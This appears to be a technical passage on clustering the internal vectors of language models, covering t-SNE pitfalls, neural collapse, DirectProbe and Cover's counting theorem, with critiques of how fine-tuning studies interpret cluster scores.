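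This insensitivity is useful because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores that added amount. The imitation data also kept the order of each point's neighbours. A t-SNE plot may therefore correctly suggest which texts lie closest together without indicating how far apart the groups are.

T-SNE can also hide groups. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that it recovers clusters that are sufficiently well separated, but *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of clusterable data whose clusters it fails to show, whatever the settings. A small share of the points can also change the plot. Bergam and colleagues plotted RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, then added 220 artificial points chosen to disrupt the plot. This could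 halve the original articles' silhouette score in the plot, although their vectors had not changed. Researchers should therefore compute scores on the model's vectors and use the plot only for ideas about what to check.

### From a good score to a claim about the model

Suppose k-means divides the vectors of 1,000 film reviews into five clusters, and their silhouette score is well above that of a Gaussian cloud with the same correlations. If the score remains well above this baseline for standardised vectors and for neighbouring values of $k$, the researcher can say that the reviews form groups at this layer under this distance. To say what the groups mean, the researcher has to read the reviews in them and check whether the clusters match other properties of the text, starting with superficial ones such as length, punctuation and source website.

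If the AMI with sentiment is close to 0, these clusters do not follow sentiment, but the vectors may still contain information about it. In the example with the four points, k-means grouped the points only by length, yet a linear probe could predict sentiment from the second number without error.

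## What happens to label-free clusters when a model is fine-tuned?

Wang and colleagues used clustering to test whether fine-tuning on conversations teaches a language model how people use words like "uh-huh" and "um". A listener says "uh-huh" (a backchannel) to show attention or agreement, and a speaker says "um" (a filler) while searching for a word. The same expression can have several functions, as with the Japanese *un*, which can express confirmation or hesitation. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a model with little knowledge of these words would give them more or less random vectors, and that fine-tuning would sort each word's vectors into clearer groups that reflect its functions.

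### Tighter clusters of "uh-huh" and "um"

They fine-tuned four kinds of model on about 150,000 utterances in English and as many in Japanese, using three tasks:

- BERT had to fill in backchannels and fillers that were hidden from it.
- GPT-2, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B had to predict the next token.
- A separate copy of GPT-2 had to predict where the other speaker takes over.

They then collected the last-layer vectors of the 15 most frequent expressions in each language, averaging the tokens when an expression had more than one. They standardised the vectors, reduced them to 100 dimensions by PCA, and ran k-means separately on each expression, such as "uh-huh" or "um". For each expression they tried every number of clusters from 2 to 15 and kept the highest silhouette score. The table gives the averages over the 15 English expressions when the model's input also included the utterances just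 before and after.

| Model and task | 100 dimensions, before | 100 dimensions, after | All dimensions, before | All dimensions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, next token | 0.182 | 0.295 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Qwen-3 8B, next token | 0.155 | 0.276 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.148 | 0.306 | 0.422 | 0.418 |
| GPT-2, turn-taking | 0.148 | 0.196 | 0.422 | 0.278 |
| BERT, masking | 0.120 | 0.178 | 0.099 | 0.143 |

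In 100 dimensions, the average rose in all 24 comparisons across models, tasks, languages and amounts of context. The result was less consistent in the original dimensions, where the average for Qwen-3 fell in all four comparisons that included context, two in each language.

Standardisation may explain the disagreement. PCA alone would normally raise a silhouette score, because it discards the directions in which the vectors vary least, but the original GPT-2's score fell from 0.422 in all its dimensions to 0.148 in 100. If Wang and colleagues standardised the vectors before PCA but not when scoring them in the original dimensions, a few very large coordinates could have produced the high scores there. The 100-dimensional results would then be more trustworthy, but the direction of the main finding would still depend on a preprocessing step.

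The averages also give each expression equal weight, although "uh" makes up about a quarter of the English occurrences and "of course" well under 1%. The score for "uh" in 100 dimensions fell in nine of the twelve English comparisons. In Llama-3 with one utterance of context on either side, it fell from 0.114 to 0.097, while the score for "right" rose from 0.206 to 0.496.

### Do these clusters reflect what the words are doing?

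Wang and colleagues take the higher scores as crucial evidence that the models learned to represent these expressions, and suggest that the clusters reflect different pragmatic functions. But they did not compare the clusters with annotated functions, so other explanations are possible. In the fine-tuned models in the table above, the best number of clusters for most expressions was 2, the smallest number they tried. The English data came from Switchboard telephone calls and MapTask, in which one person guides another along a route on a map, so two clusters of "right" could simply separate telephone calls from directions. In Japanese, *un* included spelling variants such as *unun* and *uun*, which could form separate clusters.

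Two clusters may not be two distinct groups, because k-means can split a single cloud, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their scores with those of a matching Gaussian cloud. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) made this comparison for 14 language models. K-means had seemed to separate the models' vectors far better than a random partition did, but the separation was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large as in the Gaussian clouds. This test is strict, because the Gaussian clouds inherit the directions in which real groups differ, but it still shows how much of the separation can come from the overall shape of the data.

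The effect of context also fits poorly with the idea that the clusters represent functions. People usually need the surrounding conversation to know what function an "uh-huh" serves, but the scores were generally highest when the model was given only the utterance containing the expression. For fine-tuned Llama-3 in English, the average was 0.575 without context and 0.295 with it. Without context, whenever "uh-huh" is the entire utterance, the model receives the same input and computes the same vector. These identical vectors form a perfectly tight cluster, whatever each speaker meant. Wang and colleagues suggest that context dilutes the representations with information from other words. That may be true, but a high score still need not indicate a good representation of function.

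Their prediction about the number of clusters could hardly have failed. They expected fine-tuning to raise the number if it was small and lower it if it was large, but they didn't define "small" or "large". Without context, the average number of clusters for English rose from 3.33 to 3.80 in Llama-3 and fell from 7.40 to 2.87 in GPT-2, and both changes count as support for the hypothesis.

The comparison has two further problems. Wang and colleagues placed a special marker around each expression. Only the fine-tuned models had seen this marker before, so some of the change may come from learning it. They also clustered vectors from all the conversations, including the 80% used for fine-tuning with masking and next-token prediction, so the scores for those two methods could partly reflect memorised conversations.

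The generated text is better evidence that the models learned something, because it came from the remaining 20%. Wang and colleagues gave the models two turns of a dialogue to continue. After fine-tuning, the share of backchannels and fillers in Llama-3's English output rose from 4.3% to 18.6%, and the number of different types rose from 73 to 83. BLEU, which measures similarity to the human continuation by shared word sequences, rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.070. They also report that perplexity on these expressions fell from 198 to 5.3, but they computed it on the expressions each model had generated, so the drop shows that the model became more confident in them, not that it used them appropriately.

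A model can produce fillers at a more natural rate without representing their functions separately. The study's closest test of function, meant as a check on general ability, used a linear probe to identify dialogue acts in MapTask, such as questions, agreements and acknowledgements. The probe's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 51.2% for Llama-3 but fell slightly for the other three models, for example from 56.6% to 55.7% for GPT-2. Because the probe classified whole utterances, these results don't refute the claim about individual expressions, but they also don't suggest that tighter clusters generally come with better information about function. A direct test would measure the AMI between the clusters and annotated functions in conversations left out of fine-tuning. Such annotations already exist for short feedback words in Switchboard.

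### From parts of speech to the labels of the task

In the clustering study of film reviews described earlier, Durrani and colleagues did compare clusters with labels. They fine-tuned BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT to classify sentiment (SST-2), detect hate speech, and judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They used Ward linkage to form the 600 clusters per layer. They had tried to choose the number by silhouette score, but this favoured only 10 clusters, far too few to capture distinctions such as superlative adjectives or names of months. Results with 1,000 clusters were similar.

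A cluster matched a category if it passed the 95% threshold described earlier. The category could be a part of speech, a type of phrase, a sentiment label or a cluster from the original model. As with purity, very small clusters pass this test too easily, so the researchers ignored clusters with five or fewer distinct words.

After fine-tuning on sentiment, many clusters in the lower layers still matched clusters in the original model, but the overlap shrank with depth and disappeared near the top. Even at the embedding layer, before any context enters, the overlap was only 52% for BERT, 46% for XLM-RoBERTa and 38% for ALBERT. Fine-tuning probably changes these vectors very little, so some of the mismatch may come from the clustering itself. A small change in the vectors can alter an early merge and all the later merges that depend on it. Without a comparison between two nearly identical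 models, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining mismatch reflects a real change in the representations.

After fine-tuning, the share of BERT's clusters that matched a part of speech fell from 17.6% to 11.2% over all layers, and the share that matched a type of phrase fell from 27.3% to 21.4%. The loss was concentrated in the upper layers, where fewer than 5% of clusters still matched a part of speech. ALBERT changed much more. The share of its clusters that matched semantic categories fell from 27.3% to 5.3%, perhaps because ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer and can't adapt its upper layers without changing the lower ones.

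Durrani and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging itself. In the original model, at most 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning, the figure reached about 84%. The same method and original model therefore gave opposite results for the two tasks, which is good evidence that the upper layers reorganise around whatever labels the fine-tuning uses.

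Word clusters tied to one label appeared after fine-tuning on sentiment and hate speech, but not after fine-tuning on MNLI. In ALBERT, they appeared from as early as layer 3. A single word can suggest that a review is negative, but the MNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which depends on how the two relate. Clusters of individual words may therefore not show what an MNLI model has learned.

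Durrani and colleagues tested whether the clusters were related to the models' predictions by putting words from strongly positive or negative clusters in front of sentences that the models had classified as the opposite sentiment. Words from the five most effective clusters per class flipped 41% to 45% of BERT's sentiment predictions and 69% to 77% of ALBERT's. Adding words from toxic clusters made ALBERT classify up to 91.5% of harmless sentences as toxic, but words from non-toxic clusters never had the reverse effect. The models clearly relied heavily on individual words. But strongly negative words might flip a prediction whether or not their vectors form a cluster, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the words than about the clustering.

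### Similar accuracy with different clusters

A model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it is a useful comparison because it can raise accuracy about as much as fine-tuning does. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared the two in Llama and Mistral models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They fine-tuned each model on MMLU's small development set and part of its validation set until it was about as accurate as the original model with five solved examples in the prompt. They clustered the last-token vectors of 9,181 questions from the separate test set.

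They used a density-based method that works in three steps:

1. It estimates how many dimensions the vectors effectively occupy, which was between about 4 and 22 in most cases, although each vector has thousands of numbers.
2. It estimates the density around each vector as $\rho_i = k/(N V_i)$, where $N$ is the number of vectors and $V_i$ is the volume of a ball just large enough to reach the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$.
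3. It forms a cluster around each peak in density, and merges two peaks unless the dip between them is too deep to be a chance fluctuation.

Like DBSCAN, the method doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. Raising or lowering the merging threshold did not change the main pattern.

In the first half of the network, adding examples to the prompt made questions cluster by subject. In Llama-3-8B, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the questions came from one subject, and clusters from related subjects were near each other. Fine-tuning did not produce this clustering, and the early layers of the fine-tuned model stayed close to those of the original.

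In the second half, fine-tuning made the representations cluster by answer (A, B, C or D). The ARI between clusters and answers reached about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, 0.2 in Mistral-7B and 0.45 in Llama-3-70B. With examples in the prompt, the ARI stayed below 0.05 in the two smaller models. If the labels are the correct answers, a model's mistakes limit how high the ARI can go. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B got 65% of the questions right, so clusters that matched its chosen letters perfectly would have an ARI of only about 0.28 with the correct letters, assuming the letters are equally common and the mistakes evenly spread. For Llama-3-70B, at 78.5% accuracy, the limit would be about 0.51. On this reading, the clusters closely follow the fine-tuned models' choices.

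The smaller models reached similar accuracy with and without clear answer clusters, so good performance does not require them. In Llama-3-70B, the two methods gave more similar results, with an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40 when the prompt included examples. Doimo and colleagues suggest that answer clusters sharpen as a model becomes more confident and its vectors move away from the boundaries between answers.

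Fine-tuning can also succeed without producing visible clusters. In one small, informal experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews raised its accuracy on 200 test reviews from 45.5% to 96%. A t-SNE plot showed that the last-layer vectors had moved, but positive and negative reviews did not form distinct clusters. The plot is weak evidence, since t-SNE can hide groups. But the result is plausible because GPT-2 was trained to predict every word of the reviews as well as the positive or negative label, so its vectors had to carry information for both.

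### Neural collapse

When training has only one goal, to assign each input to a class, there is a mathematical reason to expect tight clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied image classifiers on seven data sets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They found four changes in the last-layer vectors and the final linear classifier, which they named neural collapse:

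- The vectors of each class gather at their average.
- The class averages become equally long and spread as far apart as possible.
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest average.

With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from their common centre, approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Two classes end up at opposite points, and three at angles of 120 degrees. A common measure of the first change is

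$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of vectors around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the averages, and $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. It approaches 0 as the classes collapse. The silhouette score of the classes then approaches 1.

The training loss pulls examples of the same class together. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a review's score $s$ is how strongly its vector favours the correct class. The cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. Two reviews with scores of 1 and 3 have an average loss of 0.18, while two reviews that both score 2 have an average loss of 0.13. Equal scores therefore give a lower loss than unequal ones with the same average. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also indirectly discourages long vectors, and any part of a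 vector at right angles to the classifier's weights adds length without improving the score. The loss and penalty together are lowest when all positive reviews are at a single point.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) proves that every solution with the lowest possible loss is fully collapsed if the classes are equally large, the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are classes, and the network can place each training vector anywhere. If the vectors have at least one more dimension than there are classes, there are also no worse local minima in which training could get stuck.

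Fine-tuning BERT to classify texts has the same form, with a linear classifier on top of the last layer's [CLS] vector, so the theory gives a reason for classes to become tighter during fine-tuning. But fine-tuning usually stops early, and may end long before the classes collapse. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, fine-tuned BERT-base to detect toxic comments and, separately, on MultiNLI, the same inference task as MNLI. They had expected neural collapse, but it did not seem to occur within the standard number of passes through the data.

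Next-token prediction is also classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) argues that collapse should therefore occur in language models too, with the word embeddings acting as the classifier. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) measured collapse in hundreds of models trained to predict the next token. The vectors were closer to collapse in larger models and in models trained for longer. Models closer to collapse also generalised better, even among models of the same size.

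A model can move towards collapse and still be far from it. Abrahao grouped the vectors of 14 GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models by the token that came next. If the models had collapsed, vectors with the same next token would be identical. Instead, differences between such vectors made up 79% to 91% of the total variance in 13 of the models and 69% in GPT-2 XL. Broad categories of tokens accounted for only 4% to 12%, except in GPT-2 XL, and the shares showed no consistent trend with model size.

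Abrahao argues that this variation is stored information and will not disappear with more training. For example, "tea" and "coffee" both belong to the category of drinks. If the context affects which of them comes next, a model must represent contexts that favour "tea" differently from those that favour "coffee", even though the category is the same. Abrahao proves that for categories of two tokens, the spread must be at least proportional to the information that context gives about this choice, but the general case is still a conjecture. Whether or not the conjecture holds, fine-tuning by next-token prediction, as in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments, gives much less reason to expect a few tight clusters than fine-tuning on two or three labels does.

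### Tight clusters from meaningless labels

The argument for collapse assumes only that the network is flexible enough to put each training example where the loss is lowest. It doesn't depend on what the inputs contain, so it should apply equally to meaningless labels. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* reports that networks still collapse when trained on randomly generated labels. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) repeated the test with a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Making the network wider allowed it to fit the random label of every training picture and brought it closer to collapse.

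Suppose someone labelled 1,000 film reviews "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin, and fine-tuned a large model on them for long enough. The training reviews could form two tight clusters, with a silhouette close to 1 and an AMI of 1 with the coin tosses. For new reviews and new coin tosses, the AMI would be about 0. Clusters in the training data therefore can't show that a model has learned anything that applies to other texts.

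Collapse depends partly on the quality of the labels. Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, found that memorising wrong labels makes the classes spread out again, so loose clusters might be a sign of noisy data. Tight clusters do not guarantee good performance, however. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 that collapsed on its training images did not collapse on test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training went with worse test performance.

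Durrani and colleagues clustered the same SST-2 sentences that they had used for fine-tuning, so their positive and negative clusters could reflect memorised labels. Pure memorisation is unlikely, since words from these clusters also flipped the models' predictions on test sentences. Clustering the words of the test sentences would show how far the clusters themselves extend beyond the training data. Doimo and colleagues' answer clusters avoid the memorisation problem because they come from test questions.

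## What can be learned by clustering with the labels in hand?

Label-free clustering can miss a property that the vectors encode clearly, but DirectProbe, Zhou and Srikumar's label-guided method, always groups texts by the property under study. Each group contains only one label, and the method looks for a small number of groups, with no overlap between groups that have different labels.

### All the classifiers that fit the data

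An ordinary probe is a single classifier, and many others would usually fit the same data. If positive and negative film reviews form two groups with a gap between them, every line or curve that runs through the gap labels all the training reviews correctly. The set of all classifiers that fit the training data is called the version space. Zhou and Srikumar allow for a small share of errors, $\epsilon$, and define it as

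$$V_\epsilon(\mathcal{H}, E, D) = \{\, h \in \mathcal{H} \mid \mathrm{err}(h, E, D) \le \epsilon \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ contains every classifier under consideration, $E$ is the representation, $D$ is the labelled data and err is the share of training examples that a classifier $h$ gets wrong.

Nobody can list every classifier that fits the data, but each one's boundary has to pass through the space between groups with different labels, so Zhou and Srikumar measure that space instead. They argue that a wider gap leaves room for more classifiers and makes the task easier to learn as a result.

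### The algorithm on six reviews

DirectProbe is a form of agglomerative clustering with two restrictions. It merges only clusters that have the same label, and it rejects a merger if the convex hull of the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster that has a different label. The convex hull of a cluster is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. DirectProbe starts with the pair of clusters whose centres are closest and stops when no permitted merger is left.

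Suppose a model places four positive reviews at (0, 0), (1, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 0), and two negative ones at (3, 2) and (3, −1). The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

| Closest pair with the same label | Distance between centres | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews at (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | Merged |
| Positive reviews at (6, 0) and (8, 0) | 2 | Merged |
| Negative reviews at (3, 2) and (3, −1) | 3 | Merged |
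| The two positive clusters | 6.5 | Not merged |

The last merger fails because a line from (0, 0) to (8, 0) would cross the line between the negative reviews at (3, 0). DirectProbe therefore returns three clusters for two labels.

In 768 dimensions nobody can draw the hulls, so DirectProbe tests for overlap with a linear program, a standard kind of problem for which fast solvers exist. The solver looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that

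$$w \cdot x + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in one cluster}, \qquad w \cdot x + b \le -1 \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the other}.$$

If a solution exists, a flat boundary separates the clusters and their hulls do not overlap. The failed merger has no solution because the point (3, 0) lies both between positive reviews, where the score must be at least 1, and between the negative reviews, where it must be at most −1.

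Now suppose fine-tuning moves the negative reviews to (3, 4) and (3, 5) and leaves the positive ones where they were. Every merger succeeds, so DirectProbe returns one cluster per label. The weights (0, −½) and offset 1 solve the linear program. They give every positive review a score of 1 and the two negative reviews scores of −1 and −1.5.

One of three things researchers can learn from the result is the number of clusters. If a flat boundary can separate every pair of labels, no merger fails and the number of clusters equals the number of labels. A higher number means that at least two labels overlap. The number may be higher than necessary because the algorithm always merges the closest pair first and never undoes a merger.

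The labels also let us measure the distance between clusters. Of all the solutions to the linear program, the one with the shortest $w$ gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from both clusters, and the gap between their hulls is $2/\lVert w \rVert$. In the example, this gap is 4 after fine-tuning.

The distances between clusters can also be used to compare two sets of vectors. With $n$ labels and one cluster for each, there are $n(n-1)/2$ distances. Zhou and Srikumar list them for both sets and call the correlation between the two lists spatial similarity. It is close to 1 if the labels that are far apart in one set are also far apart in the other. The two sets can come from a model before and after fine-tuning, or from the training and test examples of one model.

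### What fine-tuning did to BERT

Zhou and Srikumar applied DirectProbe to the last layer of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning it separately on five tasks. Two of the tasks concern prepositions. In "she works at a bank", the semantic role of "at" is to connect an employee with an employer, while its semantic function, the meaning the word itself contributes, is location. In the table, minimum distance is the smallest gap between any two labels, and accuracy is that of the best probe they trained.

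| Task | Minimum distance before | Minimum distance after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.778 | 4.231 | 77.51 | 81.62 |
| Preposition function | 0.333 | 2.686 | 86.13 | 88.40 |
| Part of speech | 0.301 | 0.770 | 93.59 | 95.95 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.421 | 4.734 | 86.85 | 90.03 |
| Grammatical dependency | 0.345 | 1.075 | 91.52 | 94.82 |

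Distance and accuracy rose in all five tasks, but not in proportion. For preposition functions, the distance grew eightfold and accuracy rose by 2.27 points, while for dependencies the distance only tripled and accuracy rose by 3.30 points.

Distances between labels also helped predict which ones the best classifier confused. When Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of distances into three equal parts, 97% of the errors on preposition roles fell in the part with the smallest distances, which contained 54% of all pairs of labels. For parts of speech, the figures were 99% and 75%. Label frequency may explain some of this. A label with many examples usually has a larger hull, which comes closer to its neighbours, and it also has more test examples that a classifier can get wrong.

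The smallest distance between any two labels can grow even if many other distances shrink. In *A Closer Look*, Zhou and Srikumar therefore tracked the distance from each label to its nearest other label while fine-tuning BERT-base. These distances increased for all labels, although some fell temporarily.

The same paper counted clusters in five sizes of BERT. The smallest has only two layers and 128 numbers per vector:

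| Task | Labels | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17 | 3,936 | 20 | 90.76 | 91.67 |
| Grammatical dependency | 46 | 653 | 46 | 86.74 | 89.04 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 402 | 40 | 74.14 | 74.40 |
| Preposition role | 46 | 46 | 46 | 58.38 | 60.31 |
| Type of question (TREC-50) | 50 | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |

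Zhou and Srikumar conclude that fine-tuning makes the representation space simpler. For parts of speech, however, the number of clusters fell by more than 99% while a probe's accuracy rose by less than one point. Comparing the tasks before fine-tuning also doesn't suggest that fewer clusters mean higher accuracy. Parts of speech had by far the most clusters and the highest accuracy, while preposition roles had one cluster per label and the lowest accuracy.

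A few stray examples can produce a very large number of clusters. On RoBERTa-large, Zhou and Srikumar found that a linear classifier gave the correct part of speech for 99.97% of the training words, all but about five of 16,860, yet DirectProbe returned 1,487 clusters for the 17 labels. A single noun in the middle of the verbs prevents the algorithm from merging the verbs around it. DirectProbe can discard very small clusters as noise, but Zhou and Srikumar kept them all. The fall from 3,936 clusters to 20 could therefore reflect a major reorganisation or the movement of relatively few words.

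### Fine-tuning on a different task

If wider gaps make labels easier to predict, fine-tuning that narrows them should have the opposite effect. To test this, Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT-base on one of three tasks, then measured distances and probe accuracy for preposition functions each time:

| Fine-tuned on | Labels now further from their nearest neighbour | Labels now closer | Average change in distance | Accuracy on functions (%) |
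|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.75 |
| Preposition functions | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.58 |
| Preposition roles | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.53 |
| Parts of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.24 |

The researchers chose parts of speech because that task gives all prepositions the same label, so fine-tuning on it should move their representations closer together. The distances and accuracies came out in the predicted order, which is the best evidence in either paper that distance and accuracy are connected. But the test set has only 457 examples. The gain from fine-tuning on roles is about four examples, which could easily be chance, and the loss from fine-tuning on parts of speech is about 21.

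In one case, fine-tuning BERT-small, which has four layers, on preposition functions lowered its accuracy on that task from 86.26% to 85.08%. The spatial similarity between training and test examples also fell, from 0.82 to 0.44, the lowest value in the study. Zhou and Srikumar suggest that fine-tuning may do harm when it makes the training and test examples diverge too much, but they add that one case isn't enough to draw conclusions.

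The case is weaker still because the drop in accuracy amounts to about five test examples. Similarity between the training and test sets also fell in every available comparison, usually while accuracy rose. For BERT-base on preposition roles, similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.52 while accuracy rose from 74.49% to 81.14%. Some divergence is expected if fine-tuning pulls training examples with the same label together more strongly than new ones, as in neural collapse. The test set also averages only about 11 examples per function, so its distances are imprecise.

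### Wider gaps or longer vectors?

If fine-tuning doubled every coordinate in the example with six reviews, the gap between positive and negative reviews would grow from 4 to 8. But the reviews would be no easier to tell apart, because a classifier with weights half as large would give them the same scores. An increase in minimum distance from 0.778 to 4.231 is therefore not by itself evidence of better separation.

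Zhou and Srikumar reply that the clusters move in different directions and by different amounts "rather than simply scaling". This doesn't rule out scaling, which can also move clusters in different directions and by different amounts. For example, doubling the coordinates moves a review at (3, 4) diagonally by 5 units and a review at (8, 0) sideways by 8.

Two of their other results are more convincing evidence that fine-tuning did more than scale all distances uniformly. Uniform scaling would multiply every distance by the same factor, so the spatial similarity between the original and fine-tuned vectors would be exactly 1. For the upper layers of BERT-base, they report only that it was above 0.5. Fine-tuning on parts of speech also moved the parts of speech apart and the preposition functions closer together, which no single scaling factor can do.

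They regard a similarity above 0.5 as surprisingly high and conclude that fine-tuning largely preserves the original arrangement of the labels. That seems generous, because at a correlation of 0.5 the original distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones.

Scaling could still explain part of the increase in distance, and the clusters could have grown wider as well as further apart. Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge that they ignored the structure within each cluster. A simple remedy would be to divide each gap by the average distance of the examples from the centre of their cluster. For the positive reviews in the example, this average is 3.25, so the gap of 4 becomes 1.23. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change this result.

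### Separation that requires no structure

The number of clusters has a different weakness, which gets worse as vectors get longer. Three points at the corners of a triangle can have any combination of positive and negative labels, and a straight line will always separate the two. The same holds in higher dimensions for points that are affinely independent, meaning that no point lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. For such points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the equations

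$$w \cdot x_i + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n,$$

have a solution for every choice of labels $y_i = \pm 1$, because the vectors $(x_i, 1)$ are linearly independent. The solution also satisfies DirectProbe's linear program. In $d$ dimensions, up to $d + 1$ points can be affinely independent. A researcher could therefore label 769 such vectors from BERT-base by tossing a coin, and DirectProbe would still return two clusters.

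With more points than that, some labellings are no longer separable. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted those that are, and published the result in a journal article in 1965. For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and boundaries that pass through the origin, the number of separable labellings is

$$C(N, d) = 2 \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N-1}{i},$$

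provided that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points allows at least one label for the new point. It allows both if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a slight tilt of the boundary can then put the point on either side. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for $C(N, d-1)$ of the old labellings. Hence

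$$C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d-1),$$

and repeated use of this rule gives the sum.

A boundary with an offset, like DirectProbe's, counts as having one more dimension. For four points in a plane, the formula gives $C(4, 3) = 14$ of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

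The share of separable labellings is 100% up to $N = d$ and exactly 50% at $N = 2d$. In high dimensions, it drops from almost 100% to almost 0% near $N = 2d$. For BERT-base with the offset, all labellings are separable up to 769 points, and half are separable at 1,538.

DirectProbe needs each label's single cluster to be separable from each of the others, so the relevant number of points is the total for two labels. The table gives the average of this total for the tasks in the first DirectProbe paper. For two of the tasks, Zhou and Srikumar joined the vectors of two words or phrases, which doubles the number of dimensions.

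| Task | Training examples | Labels | Average examples in a pair of labels | Dimensions | Examples at which half of labellings are separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 4,282 | 46 | 186 | 768 | 1,538 |
| Preposition function | 4,282 | 40 | 214 | 768 | 1,538 |
| Part of speech | 16,860 | 17 | 1,984 | 768 | 1,538 |
| Relation between two nouns | 8,000 | 10 | 1,600 | 1,536 | 3,074 |
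| Grammatical dependency | 42,081 | 47 | 1,791 | 1,536 | 3,074 |

In all five tasks, DirectProbe found exactly one cluster per label in BERT-base. This is clearly informative only for parts of speech, because a random labelling of 1,984 points in 768 dimensions has practically no chance of being separable. In the other tasks, equal-sized labels assigned at random would almost certainly have given the same result. Real labels vary in size, so the largest pairs of labels may have too many points for this to hold, but pairs of rare labels have even fewer points than equal-sized pairs would.

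This may also explain why the smallest BERT has one cluster per preposition role but a probe accuracy of only 58%. An average pair has 186 examples in 128 dimensions, so nearly every labelling is separable.

However, Cover's formula is only a rough guide to real vectors. On TREC-50, an average pair of labels has 218 questions, far below the limit for BERT-base, yet Zhou and Srikumar found 162 clusters for the 50 labels before fine-tuning. The extra clusters could come from identical questions with different labels, since no boundary can separate identical vectors, or from vectors too close together for the solver's numerical precision.

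Real vectors may also occupy fewer dimensions than they have numbers. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended Cover's result to data made up of several low-dimensional pieces. They proved that most labellings stop being separable once the number of points exceeds twice the dimension of the smallest piece. If BERT's vectors all lay in the same 100-dimensional subspace, the limit would fall from about 1,500 points to about 200. But the vectors would have to lie in it exactly, because slight variation in the remaining directions is enough to make labels separable again, although the gaps between them may be tiny.

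The distance between clusters is therefore more informative than their number. A researcher can check both by shuffling the labels and running DirectProbe again on the original and fine-tuned models, much like the control tasks used with ordinary probes. If real labels produce far fewer clusters or much wider gaps than shuffled ones, the difference reflects how the model arranges the property. Zhou and Srikumar did not include this test.

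Cover's work also gives a reason to doubt that a larger version space is better. He called a new point ambiguous if one boundary that separates the training classes puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. When there are no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. A version space can therefore be large just because the researcher has too little data to rule classifiers out.

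### DirectProbe on larger models

Longer vectors make it more likely that a flat boundary can separate examples by label, even when the labels are arbitrary. In Llama-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 affinely independent points. Few probing data sets have that many examples for a pair of labels, so finding one cluster per label would usually mean nothing.

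Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, used DirectProbe on code models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They gave it the combined vectors of two tokens from a Python program, with labels for how the tokens are related, such as their distance in the syntax tree. DirectProbe usually returned about twice as many clusters as labels, so they concluded that the models encode these relations non-linearly.

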